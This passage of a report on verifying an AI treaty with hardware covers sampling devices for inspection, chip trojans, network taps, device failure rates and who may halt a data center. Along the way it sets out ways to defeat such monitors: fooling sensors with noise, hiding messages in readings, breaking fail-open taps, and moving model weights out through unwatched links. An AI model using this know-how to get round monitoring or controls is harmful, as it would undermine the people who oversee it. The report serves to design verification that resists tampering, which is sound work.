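The most reliable check is to take a device apart, but the verifier can't trust a device that the host has taken apart in private. Most proposals therefore have the two sides open a random sample of units and install the rest. This works well against a supplier that rigs many devices, but it can easily miss a single rigged one. It also fails if the tampering is too subtle for the inspection to find.

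### Designs made to be checked

The host and the verifier want nearly the same things from a design. MacArthur and colleagues listed design principles such as simple circuits, few functions, and documentation complete enough for an outsider to build a copy. They then made a separate list for each side by removing the principles that mattered only to the other, which cut only two from each list. The host cares more that the device holds no secrets when switched off, while the verifier cares more about seals because its device will sit in someone else's building.

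Inspecting the hardware isn't enough if the device runs a program. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, suggests that the two sides write down every function the device may have, forbid all others, and then check each stage of development against the one before. For a circuit board, they would compare the circuit diagram with the agreed functions, the list of connections with the diagram, the layout with the list, and the finished board with the layout.

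Once both sides have approved a program, the host can compare later copies with it bit by bit. This check is very reliable if the host reads the memory directly. A device that reports on its own program could be rigged to return the expected answer. It is much harder to confirm that a circuit does everything in its specification and nothing else. According to Brotz, many of the tools for this are still research projects or don't exist.

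To check the physical parts, the host can X-ray every unit and compare the images with those of a unit that both sides have already examined. X-rays leave the units intact, so the host can check the same ones it will install. An extra antenna or battery would probably show up, but a changed program wouldn't. The detonators in Hezbollah's pagers reportedly wouldn't show up either.

MacArthur and colleagues want both sides to develop the equipment together and keep identical reference copies. The host could then object to a suspicious feature before anyone builds it. They say AVNG, a project to build a radiation detector for checking plutonium, partly demonstrated joint development.

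AI verification is less ready for this because few Chinese specialists work on it. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley, California, where about 40 participants found that China had essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties.

Baker and colleagues also propose that the host oversee manufacture and assembly. Someone with manufacturing experience told them that a change to an existing chip design would normally need several layers of approval, and that many employees would know about it. A government could order those employees to keep quiet, but it would have to rely on all of them to obey. However, a chipmaker might refuse to admit a rival state's observers because they could learn its trade secrets.

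### Who handled the device last?

Brotz treats whoever last had sole control of a device as its supplier, even if someone else made it. A power meter that the verifier delivers and the host keeps overnight therefore counts as supplied by the host. The host could have changed a component so that the meter reports too little power.

The host could also learn how to fool the device without changing it. The host might find out how much electrical noise makes the sensor fail, then produce that much noise when it wants to hide something. Cankaya points out that an attacker can practice on replicas in secret until an attack works reliably.

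An open design gives a dishonest host some of the same knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification system and keeping others confidential. But a host that won't accept a black box will object to secret parts inside the device. The verifier could more easily keep secret which records it plans to check, since the host doesn't need to know this to certify the equipment.

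MacArthur and colleagues let the host make the last private inspection, then protect the verifier through random selection:

1. The two sides develop the device together.
2. The host examines several copies in private and certifies them.
3. The verifier picks one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home. The rest go into storage under both sides' seals, as spares.
4. The verifier takes apart the copy it took home and compares it with the agreed design.
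5. The two sides test the chosen device together before using it.

Suppose the host certifies five copies after secretly altering two, and the verifier randomly picks one to install and one to take home. The verifier has a 40% chance of taking home an altered copy. There is a 30% chance that it installs an altered copy and takes home a clean one, and the host can't raise that chance by altering a different number. If the verifier instead takes three home, the host's best chance of having an altered copy installed while all three are clean falls to 20%.

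If the verifier makes the devices, the host should choose which ones to open. A sample that the supplier hands over, like the camera the IAEA gave Iran in 2021, proves less because a dishonest supplier would hand over a clean one. The host also shouldn't announce its choice until the supplier has delivered the whole batch.

After the selection, both sides must ensure that nobody swaps the chosen device. The US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol* shows how the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem when supplying permanent monitoring posts. Each side put its own seals on the packed cargo. When the cargo arrived, the head of the monitoring team and a host escort examined the seals together, and the monitors opened the containers with the escort present. START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission also set rules for examining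 radiation detectors at the point of entry and storing them there.

An opened sample should never go into service, because someone could have altered it while it was open. Both sides should watch the inspection, record the serial number and destroy the sample if they find nothing. If the host finds a suspicious part, it will need the hardware as evidence. Keeping the sample under both sides' seals would make it harder for the verifier to claim that the host planted the part.

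### Simmons's buried seismometers

Simmons, who discovered the subliminal channel, also worked on seismic stations for monitoring a nuclear test ban. As Anderson explains in *Nuclear Command and Control*, the sensors would sit in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole filled with concrete. Anyone trying to reach them would probably shake the ground enough for the seismometers to detect the movement.

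If one side built the stations, the other would suspect that they had hidden functions. The host therefore had to check the equipment before burying it. The designers considered several "cut and choose" methods, in which one side makes several devices and the other picks some to take apart.

Each station also had to sign its data with a secret key. If an official had created the key, his government could later disown an embarrassing reading by claiming that he had defected and forged it. Each station was therefore to generate its own key after both sides had sealed the equipment. This also meant that the host couldn't find the key during its inspection, and that taking a sample station apart wouldn't expose the keys of other stations.

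In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons proposed linking two or more authentication channels instead of relying on a single trusted system, so that each party had to trust only the part it had supplied. Nobody could forge data undetectably unless all the parties worked together, and the host could read everything. But Simmons assumed that the equipment collecting the data already existed and considered only how someone might tamper with the data, so his method wouldn't reveal a radio transmitter hidden beside the seismometer.

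### How many devices should the host open?

If a fraction f of a large batch is rigged and the host opens n devices at random, its chance of opening at least one rigged device is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the batch is rigged, a host that opens 300 devices has about a 95% chance of finding at least one rigged device. If only 0.1% is rigged, opening 100 devices gives the host about a 10% chance, and it would have to open about 3,000 to reach 95%.

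The size of the batch hardly changes these figures, but the damage depends on how many rigged devices get through. Baker and colleagues say that close monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. If ten devices in a batch of a million were rigged, a host that opened 3,000 would have about a 3% chance of finding at least one of them.

A spy may need only one rigged tap if model weights pass through it. The host's chance of finding a single rigged device equals the share of the batch that it opens. For a 95% chance with 1,000 devices, it would have to open and destroy 950, leaving only 50 to install.

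Sampling can still deter a verifier that wants to keep the treaty. In the earlier example, any chance of discovery above 10% was enough. Opening 101 of 1,000 devices would exceed that threshold if the inspection always recognized a rigged device. Sampling would not deter a third state that wanted the treaty to collapse.

The host can make a single implant much less useful by randomly choosing where each device goes. Suppose a host receives 1,000 taps, opens 100 and installs the other 900, and model weights pass through only ten of the monitored links. A single rigged tap then has a 1% chance of landing on one of those ten. To have a 50% chance of reaching at least one, the verifier would have to rig about 67 taps, and the host would then open at least one rigged tap more than 99.9% of the time. This works only if the taps are interchangeable, so a treaty should avoid devices made for a particular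 room.

These calculations assume a perfect inspection. If the host recognizes only half of the rigged devices it opens, testing 300 devices from a batch with 1% rigged has about a 78% chance of finding at least one, instead of 95%. An inspection that wrongly flags 1% of unmodified devices would also produce three false alarms, on average, in 300 tests. Brotz suggests measuring both kinds of error by having one organization modify some designs and another look for the changes without knowing which designs were modified.

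### Changes hidden inside a chip

To inspect a chip fully, a laboratory removes its layers one at a time, photographs each with an electron microscope, and compares the pictures with the design. Chip companies already use this technique to investigate failures and patent disputes, but it destroys the chip. The workshop notes *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* treat the problem as one of quality control because nobody can fully inspect a chip and then use it.

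The work is also slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding it up by examining a different layer in each of many copies of the chip. This would work well for finding a change made to every copy, but would probably miss one made to only a few. If a rigged chip in the sample differs in only one of its 100 layers, the laboratory has a 1% chance of examining that layer. With 1% of the batch rigged, testing 300 chips this way would find a rigged one only about 3% of the time.

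Some changes to a chip leave its visible layout intact. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to control how silicon conducts electricity. Changing the dopants in a transistor can leave it permanently on or off without moving a wire or adding a part. This could make a device's secret keys easier to guess. Cankaya cites researchers who demonstrated such tampering and says it is nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) considers similar risks in standard cells, the ready-made blocks that engineers use to build chips.

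Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting another kind of tampering, which adds a tiny analog component to a chip. They cite earlier work suggesting that a laboratory could find such additions by examining selected areas of the chip. This is more plausible than finding every dopant change, because an added component has a shape that examiners can look for.

A chip can also match its design and still be dangerous because the design is flawed. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component in 2020, despite its high security certification. They also list checking that a manufactured layout matches its original design code as an unsolved problem. One way to check is to rerun the design software, but this can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a modern chip.

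*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., April 2026), an Oxford survey, covers ways to check chips from design through manufacture. Because no single technique provides enough protection, the survey recommends combining several and applying the strictest checks to the chips that could do the most damage if rigged. In a data center, that would mean checking a tap on the internal network much more thoroughly than a camera at the loading bay.

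Ilhan and colleagues also suggest that neutral authorities could check the equipment and that chipmakers could share data without exposing trade secrets. A neutral authority would need its own laboratories and technicians. Otherwise it could come to depend on the states it was supposed to check, as UNSCOM did.

### Should designers try to make a chip both sides trust?

Baker and colleagues think jointly vetted monitoring devices could work, because a tap or sensor can be much simpler than an AI chip. They still expect the vetting to be difficult. The two sides could use the same open design, scan every unit and take apart a random sample. They would then need only one type of device, and neither would have to rely on hardware it was not allowed to examine.

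Vetting the equipment would take time and money, and companies might have to disclose valuable designs. The computers that analyze the data would be harder to vet than the sensors because their chips are more complicated.

Cankaya wants researchers to give much lower priority to building processors that two rival states can trust. He argues that proving a chip has no hidden function is extremely hard, and that nuclear researchers never got beyond very simple chips. Even a network tap needs a sophisticated processor to turn light into bits. Securing such a processor well enough for one country's own security agencies takes years, but Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months.

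He proposes instead that each side use chips it trusts and check the other's output, as in the audit room. The forum version of his paper is titled *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. He would treat any foreign-made chip as untrusted, even after an inspection. The only parts both sides would need to examine are those that do no computing, such as fiber splitters, which should be easy to replace if an inspection destroys them.

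This approach requires both sides to have their own computers, and the host has to store its traffic and recalculate the results. Guards or cameras have to watch the equipment all the time. Each side still has to secure its own chips against the other's hackers, and Cankaya lists how to do that among his open questions. Cross-checking also protects less if both sides' computers share a flaw, which is more likely if they buy from the same suppliers. One prototype he cites compared the work of 30 processors, but they were identical and on a single chip.

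Comparing outputs also doesn't suit every device. Two untampered power meters on the same cable will give slightly different readings, so a rigged meter could hide a message in the last digits. Rounding the readings would remove most of the room for such a message, but the host would still have a good reason to vet the meter.

The two positions overlap. Baker and colleagues also want the host to limit what a vetted device can send, and they suggest running the same calculation on devices from different suppliers. Cankaya still relies on inspection to confirm that the optical parts contain no electronics and that the system is wired correctly.

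For a simple meter or camera, joint vetting is probably worth the effort, because the host can understand most of the device and can't easily recalculate its readings. For a network tap or an audit computer, the host is safer assuming that the other side's chip is rigged and controlling everything the chip sends. The host should still X-ray these devices and open a sample, since checking a tap's hashes wouldn't reveal an explosive in its housing.

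## Could monitoring equipment disrupt a working data center?

A network tap that passes every inspection can still fail and disable the link it is attached to. Accidental failures happen at random times and usually affect one device, whereas a saboteur would choose the time, try to disrupt many devices at once and probably make the sabotage look like an accident.

The damage a monitoring device can do depends mostly on whether power or data has to pass through it. A clamp-on meter closes around an insulated cable and senses the magnetic field of the current inside, so the current keeps flowing if the meter fails. The monitor on an optical splitter's side branch can also fail without affecting the main link. But a meter wired into the power supply can black out a rack, and the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose can cut a data center off from its users.

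### How much light can a link spare?

A splitter does weaken the main link, and engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB):

loss = −10 log₁₀(fraction of light left in the main path)

An ideal splitter that diverts half the light weakens the signal on the main path by about 3 dB, while one that diverts 10% weakens it by about 0.46 dB. Real splitters lose more light. Mission Critical Magazine gives a loss of 3.8 dB for a high-performance equal splitter on multimode fiber, the type used for short links. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, allows up to 0.2 dB for imperfections in the splitter and 0.1 dB for joining it to the fiber.

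The link still works if enough light remains after losses in the connectors and fiber. Suppose it can lose 3 dB in total, roughly the allowance for a common type of 400-gigabit link on single-mode fiber, which is made for longer distances. By Cankaya's figures, the signal loses 0.35 dB at each connector and 0.04 dB per 100 meters of fiber.

| Light diverted | Loss from the splitter | Spare margin with two connectors | Spare margin with four connectors |
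|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 dB | None | None |
| 10% | 0.76 dB | 1.5 dB | 0.8 dB |
| 5% | 0.52 dB | 1.7 dB | 1.0 dB |

Cankaya considers a margin of 1.5 dB comfortable and anything below 0.5 dB unworkable. A splitter that diverts half the light would break this link, but one that diverts 10% would leave a comfortable margin if the fiber ran directly between the machines. Corning, which makes fiber taps, puts the loss from a connector at 0.25 to 0.60 dB, so a poor connector can lose nearly as much light as the 10% splitter.

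A calculation for a typical link can miss the weak ones. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers in which the light reaching the receivers varied widely. Lasers also fade with age. He expects that even 0.5 dB of extra loss would measurably raise the failure rate across a large fleet, so he prefers splitters that send only 5% of the light to the monitor, which then needs a more sensitive detector. Multimode links have less light to spare, and copper cables carry electrical signals, which a passive splitter can't divide.

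### Delay, heat and opened servers

A splitter adds almost no delay. Engineers could tap a copper cable with a retimer, a chip that receives the signal, cleans it up and sends it on. It adds about 60 nanoseconds, the same delay as 12 meters of fiber. The gateway adds much more delay because it holds packets for 10 milliseconds or more to erase messages hidden in their timing.

Suppose a model has 100 layers and its chips exchange data twice per layer, so each token requires 200 consecutive exchanges. Two retimers on each path would add 24 microseconds per token. A gateway that held every exchange for 10 milliseconds would add two seconds per token, when a chatbot normally takes 10 to 100 milliseconds. The gateway therefore belongs at the edge of the building, where each token crosses only once. Cankaya calls the retimers' delay significant, but it looks tolerable in this example. A bigger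 obstacle may be the preparation needed before copper taps can be manufactured, which he expects to take at least a year.

The heat from a tap should be negligible. An AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts (Cisco, 2026), so a 20-watt tap would add at most 0.02%. Blocked airflow is a bigger concern. If the air passing through a server normally warms by 15°C, a badly placed box that cut the flow by 10% would raise that to nearly 17°C. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that computing speed varied by 1–2% over the day while Meta trained its Llama 3 model, because the chips adjusted to midday heat. A monitor that restricted airflow could likewise slow a data center without causing an obvious failure.

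Technicians have to unplug a fiber to fit a splitter, and they have to open the server to clamp a meter around a chip's own power cable. They might loosen something else while inside. The host could schedule this work during planned maintenance, which accounted for 47 of the 466 interruptions during a 54-day period of Llama 3's training.

Some checks also need regular downtime. Cankaya suggests, as an option, filling a machine's memory with random data to show that nothing is hidden there. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their drives. A half-hour wipe of working memory every week would use 0.3% of the servers' time.

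### The cost of one more part per chip

Large training runs are fragile because one failed part can stop thousands of chips. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours.

Suppose the host had added an inline device to every GPU and any device failure stopped the run. Suppose also that each device failed once per million hours on average. This failure rate is an assumption, since nobody has operated such devices on this scale. Across the cluster, a device would fail about every

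1,000,000 / 16,384 ≈ 61 hours

That adds about 21 interruptions in 54 days, or roughly 5%.

The assumed rate is plausible for mature hardware. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month, or about one failure per 1.3 million hours for each link. But *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between AI chips, uses an example in which each link fails once in five years, or about 44,000 hours. If monitoring devices failed that often, one would fail somewhere in the Llama 3 cluster every 2.7 hours, more than doubling the cluster's interruptions. A newly designed tap might well start out closer to the second rate.

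*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer data from a Meta cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 cluster had 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Because the newer cluster has fewer interruptions from other causes, the same inline device would increase its total by a larger percentage, about 8%.

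Salpekar and colleagues report that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to recover, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. The inline devices would add a failure every 10 hours, so the cluster would lose about one more minute of training per hour. A new method that restarts only part of the cluster cuts each stall to three minutes, which would reduce the loss from the devices to about 18 seconds per hour.

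The host could also use fewer devices. Using one per eight-GPU server would cut the increase in the Llama 3 example from 5% to 0.6%. Baker and colleagues suggest that one sensor per rack might be enough if the verifier accepted less precise results.

Another option is to install devices in pairs, so that either one can carry the traffic. If technicians replaced a failed device within a day, both devices in a pair would be down together about once in 145 years across the whole cluster. But this assumes they fail independently, and a shared software fault could disable both at once. The host would also have twice as many devices to certify.

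In a data center that only answers users' questions, a failed tap on one server would leave the others working. A gateway failure at the data center's edge could do far more damage. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs could earn $100,000 a day. If one gateway served 200,000 GPUs earning at that rate, its failure would cost more than $3 million an hour. Cankaya and colleagues say that several gateways could share the links, which would limit the loss if one failed.

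### Should work continue when the monitor fails?

A device "fails open" if traffic continues when the device stops working, and "fails closed" if the traffic stops too. A monitor attached to a splitter fails open automatically. The two sides have to choose how an inline device will fail.

A cheating host has a reason to break a device that fails open. The verifier can probably accept that risk for a single GPU, which in a day does less than a millionth of the work in the 90-day training run described earlier. An unobserved link at the edge is more dangerous, because a 100-gigabit connection could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in 80 seconds. The agreement could let a server keep working for a few hours without its tap, but require a backup monitor at the edge.

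Failing closed protects the verifier's evidence, but it also lets whoever controls the monitor halt the facility. They can do this without access to the host's computers, by making the monitor break down or withholding a signal it needs. A hacker who got into the monitor could do the same.

Some monitoring proposals deliberately limit the host's work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit on traffic between servers meant to prevent training while still letting a model answer questions. On two servers with four GPUs in total, training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second easily separated the two.

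But that limit would also have obstructed permitted work. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded it, and a model with 70 billion two-byte weights would take about 39 hours to load at that speed. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second, so a busier service might have reached the limit too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing exceptions for loading. They also tested alerts, which would be safer for the host because a false alarm would lead to questions instead of a stoppage.

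### Who can stop the work?

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires nuclear inspectors to avoid hampering or delaying a plant's operation. They may not run the plant or direct its staff, and must ask the operator for anything they need done. Under a similar rule for AI, the verifier could ask the host to shut down a suspicious job but could not have a switch to do so itself.

Baker and colleagues describe a design in which AI chips would slow down unless they regularly received the verifier's signed confirmation that the host was complying. The verifier could therefore slow the chips by withholding confirmation. To prevent abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties' approval.

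How well multi-party approval works depends on whether the parties must approve stopping the chips or letting them continue. If three parties must all sign to keep the chips running, any one of them can stop the work by refusing. If any two of the three signatures are enough, no single party can stop the work by refusing, but a cut cable still could, because the signatures would not arrive. The chips could instead keep running unless two parties signed an order to stop. Broken cables and lost keys would then not stop the chips, but the host controls the building and could block the order.

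Baker and colleagues also describe a way for the verifier to know about every license without being able to refuse one. A few of the host's own chips would issue the licenses, and the verifier would monitor all their communications. A saboteur could still halt the data center by disabling the licensing chips, so the host would keep spares in highly secure places. Rival states are more likely to accept this arrangement than an off switch controlled by the other side, and a verifier that saw a violation could still respond by leaving the agreement.

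### Telling a fault from an attack

A failed check could result from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping one bit. Cankaya points out that cheating becomes less risky if a cheater can blame a malfunction, but an agreement that treats every malfunction as a violation will soon collapse. He wants the two sides to test the system to learn which false alarms are typical. He also wants them to agree in advance on steps for disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of error or malice, but he doesn't say what those steps should be.

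Finding the cause of a fault can be hard even for a company with full access to its own machines. On the 32,000-GPU cluster, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving corrupted calculations to seven servers, and some investigations took days. *MCCL* describes another difficult fault, in which a part keeps working but slows down. A saboteur might prefer this to a clear breakdown, because it could delay a rival for longer before anyone became suspicious.

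The host can detect repeated sabotage by counting failures. In the Llama 3 example, it would expect about 21 device failures in 54 days, and would see 35 or more by chance less than 1% of the time. But one failure at a critical moment wouldn't stand out. If many devices failed in the same minute, the failures would almost certainly have a common cause, which could be a power surge, a bad update or an attack. The two sides would need to keep the failed devices under joint seal and examine them together.

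The two sides could practice diagnosing failures beforehand on a test cluster. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. The two sides could take turns secretly causing faults, some imitating accidents and some imitating attacks, to see how often the other side could tell the difference.

Trials should also measure how reliable the devices are, but comparing total interruptions before and after installation would take too long. To have a good chance of detecting a 5% increase in interruptions on the Llama 3 cluster, Meta would have needed more than two years of data with the devices and as much without them. Testing the devices separately would be quicker. If 3,000 of them ran for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, without a failure, the two sides could be 95% confident that the failure rate was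 below one per million hours.

The host could install the devices on a few racks and compare temperatures, light levels and network errors before and after. During an agreed trial period, no monitor would be able to stop work, and a failed device wouldn't count as a violation. The trial could reveal a bad design, but a saboteur would wait until it ended.
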